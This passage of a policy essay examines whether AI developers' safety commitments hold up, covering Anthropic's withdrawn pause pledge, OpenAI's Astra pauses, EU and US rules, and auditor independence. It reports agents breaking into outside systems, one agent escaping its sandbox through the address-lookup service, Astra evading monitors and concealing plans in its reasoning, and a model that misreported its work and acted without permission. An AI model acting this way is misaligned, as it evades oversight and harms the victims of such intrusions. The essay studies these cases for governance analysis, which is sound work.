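Its main argument is that the danger depends on what all the leading developers do, and that if Anthropic stopped alone, less responsible companies could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund summarise further reasons from Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting: the existing protections had taken a great deal of work, and the highest security level on a scale from the research organisation RAND is not currently possible. Karnofsky also thinks that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely".

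The practical reasons are good grounds for changing the security standards, since a promise that can't be kept protects nobody. They do less to justify dropping the pause, which was meant for when adequate protection is unavailable. That decision rests mainly on the argument about less responsible rivals, which every competitor can make about the others.

However, the old promise to pause was weaker than it sounded. The first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. The second version also allowed this whenever a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments had been conditional in principle, but that many people thought the pause was binding and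 Anthropic failed to correct them.

Both versions of the policy therefore depend on competitors, but they have different defaults. If two developers each follow the older rule and keep strong protections unless the other has weaker ones, both can stay at the strong level indefinitely. If each instead follows the newer rule and keeps basic protections until the other adopts stronger ones, both can stay at the basic level, even though each is willing to match the other. For protections to rise under the newer rule, one developer has to strengthen its own first.

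The new policy partly provides for this. Anthropic says it will adopt stronger measures if it has a clear lead, and will make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective protections if it can do so at a comparable cost. The second promise could raise standards, though Anthropic itself judges whether a competitor's protections are more effective and what they would cost.

Williams and Freund began with a "rather negative" view of the new policy and became more positive as they studied it. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep a promise it won't follow in practice. They also value the Risk Reports, which have to explain why the company decided to go ahead and which cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they fear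 other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without becoming more open.

They also point out a tension in Anthropic's position. If no company can safely act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that binds every company, and they find that it has done less than its own argument calls for. They suggest promises it could have made with little sacrifice, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

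On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February decision and accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably agreed more about Anthropic's inconsistency than about what it should have done instead.

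Anthropic withdrew the promise before any publicly known situation required the company to keep it, so a list of broken promises might leave this case out. Companies can revise their frameworks whenever they like, which lets them drop a promise without breaking it.

### Refusing the Pentagon and holding back Mythos

In the same week that it dropped the pause, Anthropic kept to another limit under pressure from the US government. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not give up its exceptions for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In response, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department designated it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might exploit. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

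Anthropic was still losing business over the dispute half a year later. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that on 3 September the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model for cybersecurity.

Anthropic kept its limits here even though OpenAI was ready to take the work, so competition does not always weaken a company's limits. But the pressure came from a customer with unusual power, not from the market in general, and the publicity helped Anthropic with other customers and perhaps with its own staff. The case also concerns what customers may do with a model, not whether the company should build a more dangerous one.

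Anthropic had also restricted access to Mythos itself, releasing it in spring 2026 only to selected organisations, including Apple. Mythos can exploit the security flaws it finds as well as report them (MacRumors, 2026). A general release would have given attackers the model before defenders had time to repair their software.

Anthropic's written policy does not seem to have required it to restrict Mythos. Williams and Freund note that the February version had dropped its references to cyber operations, which the older policy had listed only as a capability under assessment. The restriction is therefore evidence that a company will sometimes forgo sales for safety, but not that its framework made it do so. By November, Anthropic had also narrowed the restriction. It was selling the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5.2, with stronger safeguards, and reserving Mythos 5.2 for approved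 users.

### OpenAI's pauses and the release of Astra

OpenAI faced a more direct test of its framework in the summer of 2026. Its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July, and it was preparing to release a new model called Astra. The main events were these:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Late July | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks |
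| 7 August | Announced that Astra might have "Critical" cybersecurity abilities, and paused work on it that lacked stricter security |
| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause and said that its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra as Critical, and its safeguards as sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Began releasing GPT-6 Astra |
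| 20 September | Stopped training and testing its most capable models again after an agent reached the internet |
| 28 September | Cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | Ended the second pause |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. According to Fortune (2026), the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at this level while it worked out further protections. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over concerns about cyber capabilities.

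The break-in explains the two-week pause better than the framework does, though the framework better explains the extra restrictions on Astra that followed. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, places the pause in late July, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that it paused training after the incident to strengthen its systems.

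OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" from keeping to those restrictions. The company now required automatic monitoring whenever Astra used tools, which added roughly 20 percent to the computing power the monitored work used. A developer with a fixed supply of computers would get about a sixth less work done if it monitored everything with the same overhead.

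OpenAI also slowed down without waiting for its main competitor. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to go public. A company that always followed its rivals' lead would have kept going, so the slowdown is evidence of restraint, though the largest run resumed less than six weeks after OpenAI discovered the attack.

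OpenAI used the time to add safeguards, and its tests suggest that they helped. On the hardest tasks from the benchmark behind the July incident, OpenAI planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual protections, went after these targets in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests that used tricks to bypass its safeguards, compared with 59 percent for Sol.

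However, monitoring had become a less reliable protection. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than Sol does, and is less likely to reveal incriminating plans there. When researchers told it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it asked the model to hide. Even so, OpenAI was relying on monitoring as a second line of defence for a model whose reasoning was harder to monitor.

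The framework left the decision to OpenAI. An internal group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI therefore decided both that Astra was dangerous enough to need special safeguards and, 25 days after its first warning, that the safeguards were good enough. It may have been right both times, but "sufficiently minimized" has no numerical definition that an outsider could use to check the decision.

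### The second pause and a cancelled model

The new controls failed within three weeks of Astra's release. On 20 September, an agent training on a search task was supposed to have no internet access. It found that it could still use the service that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and sent questions through it to a public chatbot. Kahn notes that this was the first escape OpenAI had disclosed since announcing stronger security in August.

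According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), monitors detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. Staff stopped the task only after two and a half hours. In August, OpenAI had said its teams should pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a highest-priority alert. If this alert had that priority, staff took about five times as long as the rule allowed.

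OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The company also expected to pause again as AI develops. This was its second costly decision in three months, but it showed that OpenAI had restarted training in August with a gap in its safeguards.

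On 28 September OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks alone, but was less honest about what it had and hadn't done and more often went ahead without asking the user's permission. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

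This is perhaps the clearest case of a developer putting safety before a launch, because the model was nearly ready and better at the work customers pay for. The decision was less of a sacrifice because the faults would also have annoyed those customers. OpenAI has not said what score would have been good enough. It also did not leave the market to its rivals for long. MacRumors reports that a version of the successor, GPT-6.2, was reaching ChatGPT users by 23 November.

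### What became of OpenAI's framework

In August, OpenAI promised to revise its Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards during training as well as release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. It offers early guidelines and says the company is still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

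OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, released on 18 November, describes the protections at each stage from research to public release. According to the Japanese report, OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, monitors all their activity, and can stop their output within 35 seconds of an order. Models must pass a safety review before they move to the next stage.

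A revised Preparedness Framework does not appear to have followed by early December, so OpenAI's practices had changed faster than its formal promises. This is better than the reverse, but a practice the company has only described is easier to abandon than one it has committed to, because it can stop without having to admit that it has changed a rule.

Accounts also differ on who is responsible for the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks at the end of July. OpenAI denies this and says research leaders for each kind of risk report to its head of safety. Nobody disputes that separate senior staff now handle biological and cybersecurity risks within existing teams. This could bring safety work closer to the people building the models, or it could leave nobody responsible for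 assessing the risks as a whole. The company's structure alone doesn't show which.

### Which promises held

The cases differ in several ways that could explain their outcomes.

| Case | How precise was the promise? | Who could check? | Cost of keeping it | Recent incident? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing pledge | A percentage of an unpublished total | OpenAI | A fifth of its 2023 computing power | No | Reportedly not kept |
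| Anthropic's pause | Undefined "acceptable" risk | Mostly Anthropic | Possibly its place among the leaders | No | Withdrawn |
| Anthropic's military limits | Two named uses | Its customer | Federal business | No | Kept |
| Limited release of Mythos | No apparent written promise | Anyone | Some months of wider sales | No | Restricted, then partly opened |
| OpenAI's rule for Critical models | Defined abilities, undefined "sufficient" safeguards | Mostly OpenAI | Weeks of delay and extra computing | Yes | Kept, by its own account |
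| Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra | An unpublished standard | Anyone could see the result, but not the tests | A planned launch | Yes | Withheld |

A precise commitment helps only if someone can check it. The computing pledge contained a number and still failed. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 under a standard it had never published. Anthropic's limits on military use were specific, and the Defense Department knew exactly what it wanted and what the contract would forbid, so Anthropic couldn't give way quietly.

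The size and duration of the loss seem to matter more. OpenAI gave up weeks of training and one launch, and Anthropic gave up one very large customer. A company that promises to pause for as long as adequate protection is unavailable could lose its position in the industry, and Anthropic withdrew that promise before incurring such a loss. In the cases so far, no leading developer has accepted an open-ended loss to its competitors.

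The recent attack on Hugging Face also made caution easier to justify. OpenAI had to answer to the victim, governments and the press, and going ahead as usual might have hurt it more than a short delay. Fortune reports that the company had never before paused development over safety concerns, although its framework was more than two years old.

But companies have responded differently to incidents. Anthropic's models had also broken into real systems during tests, but the company said in August that it didn't need to slow down. Its incidents involved single agents, not hundreds working together, so it may have had less to repair. It had also rewritten its framework six months earlier so that it no longer implied a pause. Either fact could explain the difference, as could the companies' differing confidence in their safeguards.

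### Competition, politics or a change of mind

Both competition and US government policy changed between 2023 and 2026. The White House collected the companies' first promises and presented them as a step towards regulation. An executive order on AI followed, but the government later rescinded it. Condon reports that by September 2026, Trump was telling reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes". A company that loosened its framework in this period might have been reacting to its rivals, or might have concluded that officials no longer cared whether it kept its promises.

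The companies had also learned from experience, and Anthropic would have had reasons to revise its first thresholds even without competitors. Anthropic gives competition as its main reason, which is some evidence that competition mattered, but managers may also prefer blaming rivals to saying that a promise had become too burdensome.

The promises that held are just as difficult to explain. OpenAI's caution in 2026 came after a serious incident, at a time when its chief executive was calling for a slowdown and the company was preparing for a stock market listing. It also had new legal duties, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how its practices meet the requirements of California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice. Some apparently voluntary promises may have survived competition because companies were obeying the law or trying to avoid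 stricter rules.

Six cases are too few to separate these influences. Even if competition, politics, beliefs and recent incidents were each either present or absent, they could combine in 16 ways, and several were present at once in both of OpenAI's decisions about Astra. The sample is also biased towards events that companies announced or journalists uncovered, so it would not include a safety test that a company quietly shortened. Outsiders do find some of what companies leave out. According to Kahn, Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and OpenAI had not responded to requests for comment.

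The conditional commitments themselves could provide clearer evidence. If OpenAI announced weaker safeguards soon after a rival released a dangerous model, its own clause would be evidence that competition was the cause. Anthropic has promised to match better protections, so competition could also strengthen safeguards. OpenAI has now described monitoring that covers all use of its most advanced models during research, and a central system for stopping them within 35 seconds. If Anthropic lacked something as effective and could add it at a similar cost, its policy would commit it to a significant effort to catch up. Outsiders would need to know much more about both companies' systems to tell whether Anthropic had made that effort.

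## What would make safety commitments hold?

A company that cares only about money keeps a costly promise if breaking it would cost more. Suppose two extra months of testing would cost a developer €500 million in lost sales, and skipping them would bring a fine of €1.2 billion if regulators found out. The developer would then do the tests only if it thought the chance of getting caught was above about 42 percent. Laws and lawsuits raise the penalty, while auditors and whistleblowers raise the chance of getting caught. Agreements between companies lower the cost of keeping the promise, because a developer that delays loses fewer customers if its rivals delay too. Some founders have instead given part of the control to a trust or a charity, whose members are supposed to want something besides profit, but companies can game this arrangement and all the other measures.

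### Three laws and what they leave open

Three laws now set rules for the developers of the most capable models.

| | EU: AI Act | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Who must comply | Providers of models with "systemic risk" | Developers of the largest models, with most duties only for those with yearly revenue above $500 million | Much the same large developers |
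| Main duties | Test models, assess and reduce risks, secure the models, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report safety incidents |
| Time limit for reporting an incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
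| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, according to the law firm Steptoe. California's threshold is ten times higher.

For a company with $40 billion in yearly sales, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion under the EU's law and $1 million, or about 13 minutes of sales, under California's. A $1 million fine is too small to deter such a company by itself, so California's law has to work mainly through publicity and through the lawsuits and staff complaints that a published document makes possible.

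All three laws leave the most important decision, how much risk is acceptable, largely to the company. Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, a provider may demonstrate compliance by following an approved code of practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that this code lets providers choose their own level of acceptable risk but requires them to define it in advance and in measurable terms. This makes it harder for a company to adjust the limit just before a launch so that its new model passes, but it doesn't stop the company from setting a generous limit in the first place. New York's legislature had passed a stricter rule banning the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version of the law dropped it.

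California's SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to violate its own published framework. But the developer may change the framework at any time, provided it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, and the law did not prohibit the change. Enforcing promises that companies write themselves also gives them a reason to promise less. Because the state can sue over a broken commitment, a company's lawyers are likely to suggest writing "aims to" instead of "will".

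### The EU's first test

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, examine models and impose fines. The Commission's *Article 101* allows it to fine companies for, among other things, giving misleading information or refusing access to a model. A company can therefore be fined as much for hiding a problem as for the problem itself. Evaluators that depend on a company's permission cannot make a comparable threat.

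The Commission first used these powers in response to the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission would say only that it was assessing the replies.

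The law may not cover these incidents. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development, which is hard to do without looking at what happens before release. Some of the agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

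If the companies win this argument, the law will reward them for keeping their most dangerous work internal. A developer could use a powerful model for its own research for months and have no obligations to the EU until the launch. California partly closes this gap by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

### The White House accord

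The US government has relied on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. The companies monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the faults are fixed.

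Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball found no enforcement mechanism behind it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), and Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The accord had no dates until December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies then agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the end of January. These dates help because a journalist can ask on 1 January whether each company has an auditor. But hiring an auditor is only a proxy for being audited, and Stan (2026) observes in *White House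 says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract for a narrow review that ends in 2028.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the audits, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. An evaluator could help design a company's controls and then certify them. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from a rule requiring accredited auditors, but the omissions are visible in the accord's text.

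### Who picks and pays the auditor?

The best evidence on what makes such commitments hold comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required polluting plants to have regular outside audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For a random half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had engineers repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, these auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

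Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59 percent. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. The plants also polluted less, presumably because a bad report had become harder to avoid. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the choice of auditor and how much from the repeated measurements.

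After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress reformed financial auditing. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from the company in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. In 2002, Congress banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors, and created a public body to inspect auditors. The accord's board committee resembles the second reform, though the accord doesn't give it the power to choose the auditor. The accord has no counterpart to the ban or the inspections.

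Letting a developer choose its auditor can weaken an audit even if every auditor is honest. Suppose five firms could audit a developer, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of missing a certain fault. A developer that picks a firm at random gets a clean report 30 percent of the time. If it can learn enough about each firm's methods to pick one that would miss the fault, it gets a clean report whenever at least one of the five would miss it, which is 83 percent of the time. A developer that tests 27 versions of a model and publishes the best score benefits from selection in the same way.

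A pool of money and a lottery would be easy to copy, but somebody has to run them. A government office is the obvious candidate, but governments have interests too. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, says that officials at the US government's AI testing centre, a nominally independent part of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An administration that wants American companies to stay ahead might not welcome a bad test result either.

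AI audits are also harder than smoke audits. Smoke has an agreed unit and a legal limit, so a second engineer can catch a false reading. There is no agreed unit for how well a company controls its agents, so two honest auditors might disagree. Checking auditors against each other will work better for narrow facts, such as whether monitoring covered every run or how long staff took to stop an agent after an alert.

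### Asking for a brake

In June 2026 Anthropic published research on AI systems that help to build their successors. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic argued that Claude already wrote most of the company's code, and that the world had no tools for deliberately pacing AI development if it kept accelerating. Anthropic wanted a way to pause that outsiders could verify. "Pacing the Frontier", the statement behind the staff petition that blamed competitive pressure, followed a month later. It asks the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for a slowdown, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

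thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, relays a count of the early signatures. They came from 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's, with the staff numbers taken from LinkedIn. These are small shares, but they include Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies.

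The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* collects the objections. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." In a stag hunt, though, someone who will slow down only if rivals do too can be sincere. But the statement also requires no sacrifice from the companies until somebody builds the tools.

Critics also charge that leading companies want rules that protect their position. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the big American companies are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models, which anyone can download, erode their commercial edge. Amodei answered a similar accusation in October 2025. He said that harming start-ups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers, and that SB 53, which Anthropic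 had supported, exempts companies with revenue below $500 million.

That answer works well for disclosure rules. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 2 percent of the revenue of a company just above the exemption threshold and 0.025 percent of the revenue of one with $40 billion in sales, so the exemption protects the companies that the rule would hurt most. The answer is weaker for a limit on the pace of development, because such a limit would keep the leading company ahead. A company can believe in the danger and still profit from the rule. The sensible precaution is to let somebody else write the rule, which is at least the request made in the statement.

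### Promises that start together

Companies can make a conditional promise without waiting for a government. Several developers could sign an agreement to each hold back a certain kind of model, which would bind them only once all of them had signed. Signing first would then carry no risk, which solves the trust problem in a stag hunt. It isn't enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because each signatory would still gain by cheating once the agreement took effect.

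The condition needs careful drafting. If six companies are each 90 percent likely to sign, and decide independently, the chance that all six sign is only 53 percent. If five signatures are enough, the chance rises to 89 percent, but the signatories may have to accept one rival outside the agreement. A company that wants credit for a commitment without having to keep it can insist on a condition that will never be met, such as the signature of every Chinese laboratory.

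Inspectors also have to detect secret training quickly, because slow detection makes restraint harder to sustain. Large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors can observe without reading a company's code. But computing power is again a proxy. Reinforcement learning uses much of its computing power to generate answers, so a company could disguise training as serving customers. It could also spread training over several sites, or use better methods to make the same progress with fewer chips.

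Competition law is another obstacle. Two companies that agree to delay their next models act like a cartel, because they give customers less than competition would have. A safety motive may not protect them. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members because, it said, low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

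*OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the three companies had been working together for several weeks by mid-September. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that collective safety mattered more than first getting an exemption from competition law. A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would exempt the sharing of data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. It would protect companies that warn each other, but not companies that agree to slow down. A limit imposed by law would avoid the competition-law problem because the companies would not have to make an agreement with each other.

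International declarations have so far been vague. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) describes a declaration of 9 November by six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts could still be useful, since a company that learns of a rival's escaped agent can check its own systems for the same vulnerability, and sharing the alert does the rival little harm beyond embarrassment.

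### Who has the last word inside a company?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, and its trustees may not directly own Anthropic's shares, so they lose no money if the share price falls. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that before its listing in November, the company added a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything except electing the trust's majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold this share through a company they own, and the arrangement ends if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days.

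Shareholders who want faster releases can thus do little except sell. The founders have also pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, and can do so without losing their votes. If a delayed release cut the share price by 5 percent, a founder with $10 billion in shares would lose $500 million, but only $100 million after giving away 80 percent of them. The structure protects much less against errors the founders make in good faith, including the belief that the world is safer if Anthropic wins. The trust already existed when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and the trustees either agreed with the change or did not stop it. The company can also amend the trust's powers.

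OpenAI's board is the best-known test of such a structure. In November 2023 the directors of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff, many of whom were about to sell shares at a high price, threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but they could not keep him out without losing most of the company's staff.

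OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and received about 26 percent of its shares. Under an agreement with the attorney general of Delaware, the directors must consider only the mission, not the interests of shareholders, when they decide on safety and security. However, the foundation's wealth is now mostly OpenAI shares. At the company's valuation of $500 billion at the time, a 5 percent fall would have cost the foundation $6.5 billion that it could otherwise have spent on charity. Trustees who are not allowed to hold shares have less financial reason than the foundation to protect the share price at the expense of safety.

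### Staff, courts and insurers

Employees usually know about a broken promise long before an auditor does. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of its models months before the attack on Hugging Face, and that the company ignored those concerns. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after journalists reported it.

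People who speak up often suffer for it. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied large American frauds and found that 82 percent of the employees who revealed one under their own name said they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties changed. Financial rewards encouraged employees to come forward. In health care, where whistleblowers can claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

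California's SB 53 forbids retaliation and requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, but offers no reward for reporting. It mainly protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who finds a problem while working on something else may not be protected, and a company can choose to give few people such a job.

Courts can make a developer pay for harm that rule-makers did not foresee. OpenAI faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face attack, under a state law against computer misuse. Duball reports that the plaintiffs reject the defence that the agents acted on their own. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", so they can at least factor the risk into the share price. But a lawsuit needs a victim who can trace the damage to its source, and a company can't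 fully pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. Liability also gives lawyers a reason to advise against recording safety concerns, because a court might later read them.

Insurance can turn a distant risk into a yearly expense. Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance per year of causing $10 billion in damage, and pays a premium of $100 million to cover it. If $30 million of safety work would halve the risk, and the insurer can verify that the work was done, the premium falls by $50 million and the work pays for itself. If the insurer can't verify it, the premium stays the same, and insurance makes the developer more careless because someone else now pays for the damage. Insurers do not seem confident that they can verify such work. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several, including AIG and W. R. Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude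 AI from some policies.

### The case against binding rules

A law written too early can lock in the wrong standard. Anthropic's old framework required a level of security that, according to the man who led its rewriting, is not currently achievable. A legislature that had copied the framework would have made that level a legal requirement. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said in September that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of the House's task force on AI. A threshold based on the amount of computation used in training may also become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power.

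Rules can also reward paperwork. METR (2025) published a safety framework template with example wording and blank sections, based mainly on the EU's code and partly on California's law. METR says it does not believe the document reduces risks to acceptable levels. A company could complete it in an afternoon and appear largely compliant. A regulator who grades documents will get better documents, just as Kerr's insurance office got fewer complaints. The remedy is to check facts that better writing can't change, as the engineers in Gujarat did when they remeasured the smoke.

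The objection about foreign rivals is strongest against a pause. The economist Christian Catalini, quoted in The Next Web, asked why Chinese developers would hold back just because American ones did. Nobody has a good answer that doesn't involve some form of agreement and inspection. If Chinese developers used an American pause to catch up, the most capable models could end up with companies that no American or European regulator can question. The objection is much weaker against reporting an incident within 72 hours or letting an auditor see the monitoring records, because neither delays a model by more than a few days. The EU's law also applies to any company that sells there, wherever it is based.

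American developers were not free to decide for themselves in the summer of 2026, though opponents of binding rules often treat that freedom as the alternative. Nolan reports that the government had Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspended for several weeks under export controls and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, with few published rules to explain either decision. Companies can't plan their testing around such ad hoc decisions the way they could around a written standard, even a clumsy one.
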